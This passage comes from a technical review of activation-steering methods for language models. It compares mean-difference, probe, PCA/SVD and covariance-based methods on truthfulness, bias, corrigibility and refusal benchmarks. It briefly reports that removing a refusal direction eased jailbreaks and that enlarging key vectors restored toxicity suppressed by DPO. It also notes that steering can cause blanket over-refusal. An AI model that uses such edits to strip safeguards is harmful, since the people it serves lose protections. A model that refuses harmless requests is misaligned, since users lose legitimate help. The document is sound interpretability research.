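SVD of Ω⁺ gives the directions in which the neutral activation varies together with the positive one. SEA keeps enough of the top directions to reach a chosen share of the energy, such as 99%. It discards the top directions of Ω⁻ and keeps the rest. It then projects each new activation onto both sets, adds the results, and rescales the sum to the original overall size.

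In the simple case where both matrices have the same singular vectors, a direction strong only in Ω⁺ doubles before the rescaling, and one strong only in Ω⁻ disappears. Topic is presumably strong in both, so one projection keeps it and the other drops it, which leaves it unchanged. Unlike SVD of the difference matrix, SEA needs correct labels. If a random half of the labels were wrong, Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ would be equal on average and the edit would do almost nothing.

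| Method | What it optimises | Uses the labels' sign? | Directions | Effect of large variation between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | Squared distance after a fixed shift | Yes | One | Cancels on average, but needs more pairs |
| Linear probe (ITI) | Classification of activations | Yes | One | Gives variable directions less weight |
| LAT | Variance of differences in random order | Only to orient the result | One | Can dominate the result |
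| SEA | Covariance with positive and negative activations | Yes | Many | Mostly unchanged if both classes share it |
| SVD of the difference matrix | Squared projections of the differences | Only to orient the result | One or several | Can dominate the result |

Qiu and colleagues tested SEA on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, using 2,000 pairs of factual and hallucinated answers from another dataset. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, SEA raised accuracy from 36.96% to 39.41%, while ITI reached 37.01%. The test has 817 questions, so the model answered about 20 more correctly with SEA. When the model wrote its own answers, the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 33.29% to 33.66%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data raised it to over 42%.

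On a test of social bias, linear SEA raised accuracy only from 43.02% to 43.80%, while a version that first transforms the activations with a nonlinear function reached 56.17%. This fits Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that biased and unbiased answers are not linearly separable in the model's activations. If so, no linear method discussed here would find the whole contrast between them.

### Seven behaviours in a chat model

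Im and Li compared CAA, ITI and two forms of PCA on Llama-7B-Chat, using seven behaviours that included refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction from people) and wealth seeking. They built each pair from a question with two answer options, one of which showed the behaviour, and steered at layer 13. They measured the probability of that answer when steering towards the behaviour and when steering away from it. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored free-form answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the individual behaviours.

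| Method | Steering towards | Steering away | Gap | Gap in GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 71.1% | 22.6% | 48.5 points | 1.09 |
| ITI | 56.2% | 33.1% | 23.1 points | 1.65 |
| PCA of differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | 11.4 points | −0.05 |
| PCA of activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | 8.2 points | 0.24 |

CAA had the strongest effect on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test, in both directions. PCA of the differences had almost no effect on refusal. The probability was 64.5% when steering towards refusal and 63.0% when steering away, compared with 87.5% and 23.3% for CAA.

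The free-form results are more mixed, with CAA best on four behaviours and ITI on the other three. ITI's higher average comes mainly from corrigibility, where its gap was 7.58 points and CAA's was 2.28.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PCA. Im and Li scale each principal component to length 1 and multiply it by at most 3, but they leave the mean difference at its natural length. If that length is large, CAA changes the activations much more. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids this problem by rescaling its combination of principal components to the length of the mean difference. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Im and Li also plot the corrigibility activations and find that the principal component doesn't separate the two classes.

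One possible cause is the answer letter. If the desired answer is A in half the questions and B in the rest, the difference between the two letters changes sign from pair to pair. It would add little to the mean difference but could add a lot of variance, as length did in the weak-contrast example.

Subtracting the average is another likely cause. Im and Li consider the case where every pair has the same difference vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but PCA can't, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros. SVD of the raw differences would also recover the vector, up to its sign and length. Their result is therefore strong evidence against centred PCA but weaker evidence against the SVD that AlignEZ and ProFS use.

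On questions where the model already favoured the desired answer, CAA lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while ITI raised it slightly. A fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, even one that is already on the preferred side. A projection avoids this particular problem because it doesn't change an activation that has no component in the subspace.

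### AxBench

AxBench tests a wider range of concepts. Wu and colleagues used two layers from each of two instruction-trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts per layer. Each method learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, a language model rated whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any of the three ratings is low.

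| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference was better than both forms of PCA at detecting concepts and at steering, at each of the four layers. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference but steered less than half as well. This fits the numerical example, since a direction that reliably separates two classes may not be the one that leads from one class to the other.

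*SwordBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness of PCA on image vectors. Linear classifiers separated the classes almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.0 on the same kind of detection measure, while PCA scored 0.59 to 0.66.

AxBench is a hard test for decompositions because its positive and negative examples respond to different instructions, so subtracting within pairs would not remove the topic. PCA is also fitted only to the positive examples, and many of the concepts are themselves topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Preference pairs should suit SVD better, but the size of the gap in detection still suggests that the largest variation is often not the intended contrast.

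Prompting did far better than any of these steering methods. In Adila's test of AlignEZ, prompting usually made the answers worse, but that test used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Using variance as a filter

Xenos and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to testing uncentred SVD. Their RepE baseline takes the top singular vector without subtracting the target class's average, so the contrast between the classes remains in the matrix. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly the models expressed a personality trait or an emotion after steering. The reported settings also had to keep the text fluent and relevant.

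| Model | Test | Unsteered | CAA | RepE | PCA | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Personality | 66.9 | 75.2 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| | Emotion | 16.5 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Personality | 67.7 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 81.2 | 68.3 |
| | Emotion | 19.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 20.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Personality | 60.7 | 77.2 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 61.7 |
| | Emotion | 23.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 24.8 |

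CAA beat RepE every time, but on emotions the gap was only 0.5 to 2.2 points. RepE's singular vector did much better here than the singular vector in Im and Li's experiment, plausibly because some contrast between the classes remained. A method based on several principal components of the target class beat CAA on Llama and Qwen but did worse than CAA on Gemma. Extra directions can therefore help, although this method also had the advantage of choosing the number of components separately for each concept.

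SEA had almost no effect. It only rescales components that an activation already has, so it probably can't add emotion to neutral writing. It may work better for truthfulness, if the model's activations already contain the relevant information.

The method that Xenos and colleagues propose, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), uses variance to clean the mean difference instead of replacing it. It starts with the displacement δ of the target class from the average of all the class means. For each class it then computes a scatter matrix *S*, the average outer product of the activations after subtracting that overall average. CCS keeps the top eigenvectors of

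S_target − r × (average S of the other classes)

and projects δ onto them. The number *r* sets how strongly the method penalises variation that occurs in the other classes.

The same subtraction would fix the weak-contrast example, where SVD ranked length first because DᵀD/4 was diag(1, 9). If unrelated pairs had the matrix diag(0, 9), subtracting it would leave diag(1, 0), whose only nonzero entry is on the refusal axis.

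Xenos and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately introducing a confound. For ten AxBench concepts, they took about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. Steering with δ alone then scored 0.306, compared with 0.565 on balanced data, and δ had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. CCS scored 0.543, and its vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. An average can therefore absorb a large part of a consistent confound, and adding more examples with the same imbalance would not fix this.

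CCS beat all the other steering methods in each of the 12 combinations of model and test, though prompting did better than CCS on AxBench. Xenos and colleagues designed CCS and ran the baselines themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their human raters did rank the methods they saw in the same order as the automatic judge.

Applying CCS to preference pairs would require extra texts that vary in length, format or topic but not in preference, because a preference dataset has only two classes. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten additional concepts gave most of the benefit, so researchers may need only a modest amount of extra data if they know which nuisances to include.

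### Mean differences from preference data

The tests above mostly concern concepts or behaviours defined in advance. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, applied the mean difference to ordinary preference datasets for mathematics and coding. Their method, PALRS, uses 100 pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without the questions. It computes the mean difference in the residual stream at several layers and token positions, selects one of these vectors, and adds it as the model generates text.

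On five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the mathematics vector improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The score of the largest model, Llama 8B, rose from 0.72 to 0.82, and OLMo's rose from 0.75 to 0.77. The coding vector raised every model's score on a programming test by 0.02 to 0.10. Scores on five unrelated tests changed little for most models.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because La Cava and Tagarelli report the best configurations and found effective data subsets and steering strengths by grid search. PALRS also outperformed DPO, but DPO used the same 100 pairs, and Uppaal and colleagues found that DPO achieved little with so few pairs.

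A small angle between the chosen and rejected activations of each pair doesn't imply that the differences point in a consistent direction, although La Cava and Tagarelli argue that it does. For example, if one pair has chosen activation (100, 1) and rejected activation (100, 0), and another pair has these swapped, the angle is tiny in both pairs but their difference vectors are exact opposites. A better check would be the ratio of the squared length of the mean difference to the average squared length of the difference vectors, which is 1 if they are all the same and near 0 if they cancel.

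PALRS's selection rule is also surprising, because it selects the mean difference that has the largest inner product with the average chosen activation at its layer. ProFS does nearly the reverse, removing the component along the average non-toxic activation to protect frequent words. The two choices may be compatible, because adding more of a component that text needs is less risky than deleting it. But a large inner product doesn't show that a vector separates good answers from bad ones.

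PALRS shows that a single average can carry useful information from preference data. La Cava and Tagarelli compare it with the unsteered models and with DPO, so we can't tell from their results whether SVD would have done better. We can't tell from AlignEZ's comparison with CAA either, because the two methods had about equal average gains but used different data.

### When SVD has an advantage

SVD needs no training, which is an advantage over DPO and probes. The mean difference needs none either, and it takes even less compute. The better arguments for SVD are about how it handles wrong labels and multiple directions.

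Wrong labels don't affect the mean difference much unless they are common. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, the mean difference shrinks to 60% of its length while the random variation stays about the same. Estimating its direction equally well then requires about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many pairs, which is often feasible. With 40% wrong, it requires 25 times as many.

SVD is therefore most appealing for data like AlignEZ's self-written pairs, where about four in ten of the intended labels did not match a reward model's scores. But it works only if the preference contrast is larger than any nuisance variation.

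Multiple directions are most useful for removal. ProFS can remove several kinds of toxic language at once, whereas projecting out the mean difference removes only one combination of them. For steering that adds a fixed vector, the mean difference is the natural default, and adding a filter like CCS makes sense if the mean difference contains a known confound.

SVD is less reliable for separating a preference into its components, because its directions have to be at right angles to each other. Suppose two pairs differ by (2, 0), a refusal contrast, and two others by (1, 1), a politeness contrast. The singular vectors are (0.97, 0.23) and (−0.23, 0.97), and neither matches either contrast exactly.

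A sparse autoencoder does not have this restriction. It is a network that learns a large set of directions and represents each activation using only a few of them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that giving a sparse autoencoder more dimensions produced finer concepts, while using more singular vectors did not. Removing the autoencoder's refusal direction also made a model easier to jailbreak than removing the corresponding SVD direction, but the paper considers neither method better in general. Sparse autoencoders steered worse than the mean difference in AxBench, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform such simple baselines.

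The cosine between the mean difference and the first singular vector is a quick check of whether the choice between them matters for a given set of preference pairs. If it is close to 1 or −1, both methods steer along almost the same line, and SVD adds little unless the edit uses more than one direction. A cosine near 0 may come from a nuisance feature or widespread label errors, and reading the pairs with the largest projections onto the singular vector should help to tell which.

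## What the directions stand for

SVD returns directions without labels. Researchers infer that a direction stands for helpfulness because they chose the preferred texts for being helpful. But the two texts in a pair also differ in other ways, and subtracting their activations keeps all of those differences.

### One pair and its differences

The two answers to the request for a Twitter thread calling global warming a hoax show how many features can differ within a single pair. Suppose they formed a preference pair, with the refusal preferred. The last column of the table is a guess at what would happen to each feature over many such pairs.

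| Feature | Refusal | Thread | Over many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Global warming | Global warming | Cancels within each pair |
| Response to the request | Declines | Complies | Recurs |
| Refusal phrase | In the opening words | None | Recurs |
| Length and format | One sentence | Long numbered list | Probably recurs |
| Tone | Careful | Assertive | Probably recurs |
| Facts mentioned | Scientific consensus | Sun and volcanoes | Varies |
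| Final token | A full stop | "eruptions", where the text breaks off | Recurs if harmful answers are cut off more often |
| Description in the prompt | Responsible assistant | Malicious assistant | Recurs |

Subtraction removes only the subject. The facts mentioned should mostly average out over many pairs, but the features that recur will not.

The final token is a particular concern for AlignEZ, which reads the activation there. After a full stop, the model predicts the start of a new sentence or the end of the text, while after "eruptions" it will probably predict a full stop. If the dispreferred answers hit the length limit more often, part of the "harmful" direction could represent only that a sentence is unfinished.

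In the role-play prompts, Adila and colleagues tell the model to pretend only when they ask it to describe a bad answer, so the pairs may contrast speaking normally with playing a part, as well as good with bad. AlignEZ's published formulas compute activations from the answers alone, so the prompt can influence the difference vector only through the wording of the answers. If the code instead includes the prompt before each answer, attention can also carry the description into the activation.

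Base models also drift off the subject. If one answer drifts and the other doesn't, even the subject no longer cancels.

The toxicity pairs behind ProFS have different confounds. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) generated both texts in each pair with GPT-2. They always chose the most probable next token for the non-toxic text, but used PPLM with a toxicity classifier for the toxic one. The two texts therefore differ in how they were generated as well as in toxicity. The classifier was trained on online comments, which may help explain why the ProFS directions lie close to informal words as well as obscenities.

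### Three claims and their tests

The statement that a subspace represents helpfulness can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Separation: the directions distinguish preferred from dispreferred answers | Find the directions with some pairs and count how many held-out pairs they order correctly | A rule that uses only length or refusal phrases |
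| Control: changing the activations along the directions changes behaviour | Make the edit and measure the model's answers | An edit of the same size along random directions |
| Transfer: the directions carry the concept to other topics and prompts | Find the directions with one kind of query and use them on others, including queries the model already handles well | Directions found with the new queries |

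Directions that seem to separate kinds of activations can fail to do so on new data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, extracted three directions that contrast kinds of failure in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. Removing them lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. But when the study found the directions with one part of the data and tested their removal on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Steering along these directions did not reliably change the model's behaviour, and steering along their shared component lowered performance by 12.1 points.

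A direction can control a model's behaviour without transferring to other cases. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that judged whether one statement follows from another. The model correctly said that "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it also said that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob", and it never recognised a contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average activation on successes. Steering along the difference raised accuracy on the contradiction questions from 0% to 100%.

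The vector had captured the answer "contradiction" and not the reasoning, because success on the contradiction questions had always meant giving that answer. When Yuan and Vlachos used it on questions that the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now reported contradictions where there were none. Using the first principal component instead of the mean difference gave almost the same result, with accuracy falling to 44.2%.

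The same thing could happen with a red-teaming subspace. If every preferred answer is a refusal, steering could make the model refuse more often without improving its ability to recognise harm. On a test of only harmful requests, this would look like complete success. Steering the model on harmless requests and counting the refusals would check for this.

AlignEZ's main results don't test transfer, because the method is tested on the same queries it uses to find its directions. ProFS provides some evidence of transfer, since its training pairs start from Wikipedia sentences but it also reduced toxicity on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Its directions are therefore unlikely to reflect only the subjects of the training pairs, although they could still reflect differences in register, which could also transfer.

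### Steering that fails on individual inputs

Most research on when steering fails uses the mean difference instead of SVD, but it is still relevant because SVD directions come from the same difference vectors.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering with the mean difference on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait, such as sycophancy. They measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that shows the trait relative to the other answer's. For every trait, the effect varied widely between questions, and on some questions steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, this happened on almost half the questions.

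Steering can raise the average relative score even when it lowers the score on many questions. For example, if it raises the score by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average gain is 1.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. Balancing makes the letters cancel in the average vector, but steering still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the dataset. Steering also tended to work better towards "Yes" than towards "No".

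Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. This suggests that steering transfers fairly well to new prompts, although the effects were weaker on average and the tests didn't change the topic.

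Vectors also transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

The same traits tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that whether steering works depends mostly on the dataset. If this also applies to preference data, choosing better pairs may matter more than choosing between SVD and the mean difference.

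Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the difference vectors. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked best when the individual difference vectors had a high cosine similarity with their mean. It also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the mean difference.

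SVD also benefits when the difference vectors point in similar directions. If every difference vector has length 1 and their average cosine with the mean difference is 0.8, at least 0.8² = 64% of their total squared length lies along the mean difference. The first singular vector must capture at least as much, because it maximizes this share. SVD therefore probably finds nearly the same direction as the mean difference on datasets where the mean difference works well.

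Similarity among the difference vectors isn't enough to identify what the pairs have in common. For example, if every preferred answer opens with an apology, the apology also makes the vectors more similar.

Braun and colleagues found that the prompt format can strongly affect the direction. For each behaviour, they computed a vector with each of seven types of prompt, some of which included an instruction, worked examples or the answer letter. The vectors from all seven types steered about equally well, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples with the same type of prompt gave cosines above 0.99.

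If the vectors represented only the behaviour, they should have been almost the same. Two vectors of equal length might instead each combine a shared behaviour part with a separate format part, with all three parts at right angles to one another. Their cosine would then be the fraction of squared length that belongs to the shared part, so a cosine of 0.07 would mean that 93% of the squared length comes from the format. Another possible explanation is that the model has several directions that produce the same behaviour. In either case, a vector can steer a behaviour without being *the* direction for it.

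Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), gives a fuller account of the same work and concludes that steering fails when a single linear shift is too simple for the way the model represents a behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that one dataset may mix several behaviours that the model represents separately. This would also scatter the difference vectors, but a subspace with several dimensions might then succeed where a single vector fails. The existing experiments don't test this. Braun and colleagues expect their results to apply to other steering vectors but are unsure about methods that use projection matrices, such as ProFS.

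### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour

AlignEZ has one experiment that bears directly on whether its directions stand for separate values. Adila and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B and 300 prompts from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They extracted one subspace each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then applied two at a time. The two weights always added up to 1 and ranged from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. Reward models scored the answers.

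Raising the weight on humour relative to helpfulness or harmlessness made the answers score higher for humour and lower for the other trait. Changing the weights between helpfulness and harmlessness had little effect. Adila and colleagues attribute this to an inherent correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness, and report that the directions for the two traits were similar.

The algebra shows why similar directions prevent a trade-off. Let *v* be a helpfulness direction, *w* a harmlessness direction and α the weight on helpfulness. If AlignEZ strengthens both, the total edit to an activation *x* is approximately

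α tanh(x·v) v + (1 − α) tanh(x·w) w

If *v* and *w* are the same, the combined edit equals tanh(x·v) v for every α, so changing the weights does nothing. If the two edits have length 1 and are at right angles, changing α from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the activation by 1.13. If their cosine is 0.9 instead, the same change moves it by only 0.36.

Adila and colleagues describe their measure of similarity as the average cosine similarity between the alignment vectors of different preferences. If this is an average over many singular vectors, positive and negative cosines could cancel, because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary. Squaring the cosines prevents this, but when AlignEZ keeps a complete set of *d* directions for each preference, the squared cosines average 1/*d* whatever the preferences are. The angles between small subspaces would be a better measure.

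The directions for helpfulness and harmlessness could be similar for several reasons. The model may represent both as one value, something like the general quality of an answer. The directions may instead reflect a shared style, since helpful and harmless answers both tend to be polite, serious and complete, while humorous answers sound different. The two sets of pairs may also contain much the same contrast, because a helpful answer to a question about cooking, for example, is almost always harmless too.

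The scoring could have made the trade-off look weaker than it was. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from two outputs of a single reward model, while the humour score came from a separate classifier. If the two outputs tend to rise and fall together, the scores would understate AlignEZ's control. That correlation can't explain why the directions were similar, though, because the reward model wasn't used to compute them.

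The experiment is weak evidence for a shared value, since shared style or correlated data would produce the same result. Suppose activations have three entries, for helpfulness, harmlessness and politeness. If the preferred answers are one unit higher in each entry, the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs both have the difference (1, 1, 1). SVD then returns the same direction for both, even though the model represents the three qualities separately.

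Queries on which the two values conflict would be a better test. For a request about picking locks, researchers could compare two equally harmless answers in the same style, only one of which is useful, and then two equally useful answers, only one of which is dangerous. In the example, the differences would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If such pairs still gave similar directions in a real model, a shared value would be much more plausible.

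Adila and colleagues also applied all three subspaces at once. They report that the edited base model scored higher than the instruction-tuned version prompted to be helpful, harmless and humorous. This is evidence that the edits can control the model's behavior, but the same result could occur without three separate concepts. If helpfulness and harmlessness share a direction, combining their subspaces may apply the same edit twice.

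### Removing a feature and routing around it

A change in behaviour also doesn't show what happened to the feature inside the model. The 2024 study by Lee, Bai and colleagues that produced the toxicity pairs illustrates this. Their linear probe, trained on GPT-2 medium's last-layer activations, detected toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 MLP value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and applied SVD to them. This differs from SVD of a matrix of activation differences because the value vectors are part of the model's weights.

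The first singular vector was closest to insults and obscenities. The third was closest to "girlfriends" and words for sex and women's bodies, and Lee, Bai and colleagues note that it is gendered. Removing such a direction could suppress ordinary writing about women as well as abuse.

The table compares the results of subtracting a direction from the last-layer activations with those of training the model with DPO. The strength of each subtraction was chosen so that perplexity would be similar to DPO's.

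| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| First singular vector subtracted | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| DPO, with seven key vectors enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The last row is the most revealing. Each value vector has a matching key vector, and an activation triggers the value vector when it has a large inner product with the key. DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged, but it made many tiny changes in earlier layers that shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic vectors less often. When Lee, Bai and colleagues made seven of the toxic key vectors ten times larger, the activations triggered the toxic value vectors again and the model became as toxic as before.

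This affects how to interpret decompositions that compare a model before and after training. In this case, the average change in activations pointed away from the triggers of toxic language. An SVD of those changes would probably find the direction of that shift, which isn't necessarily the direction that represents toxicity.

ProFS instead removes the toxic subspace from the value vectors themselves. Enlarging the keys would not restore the removed components. Toxicity outside the subspace would remain, however, as gender information did in the debiased word embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

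### Impure directions and better-matched pairs

Supporters of these methods can reply that a direction can be useful for control without representing a single concept. Someone who wants a model to write fewer insults may not mind if the direction also represents informal language. They can measure whether insults become rarer, and what else changes, without interpreting the direction. This reply is good for narrow uses where the test inputs resemble the real ones.

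A mixed direction gives weaker support for broad claims about safety, because it can have side effects that nobody thought to measure. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* cites earlier findings that a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and that steering towards awareness of gender bias increased age bias. In its own experiments, the mean difference between very unsafe and safe answers also included components related to refusal.

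The other reply is to build better pairs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts alternative answers to the same question where the data allow, because this reduces confounding by content. It also gives every question equal weight, so questions with many answers don't dominate the average. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead matches individual tokens. For each token in the unsafe answers, it finds the token in the safe answers with the most similar activation and subtracts that token's activation. This would avoid comparing a full stop with "eruptions", although very close matching could remove some of the contrast.

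Researchers can also remove a known confound after extracting the direction. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment with topic-skewed data, removing the topic direction from the steering vector raised its score to 0.583, slightly above the ordinary vector's score with balanced data. This required topic labels, which are easy to obtain, though labels for something like tone are harder to get.

Researchers who match pairs also have to decide which concept they want. For the global warming request, a closely matched pair could be two threads of equal length, one arguing that warming is a hoax and the other that it is real. Their difference vector would contain little difference in format and no refusal, so the resulting direction would concern accuracy about the climate. To find a refusal direction, researchers have to keep the refusal and match everything else, for example by comparing a one-paragraph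 refusal with a one-paragraph answer that complies. They could also vary the wording of the refusals so that no single phrase recurs in every pair.
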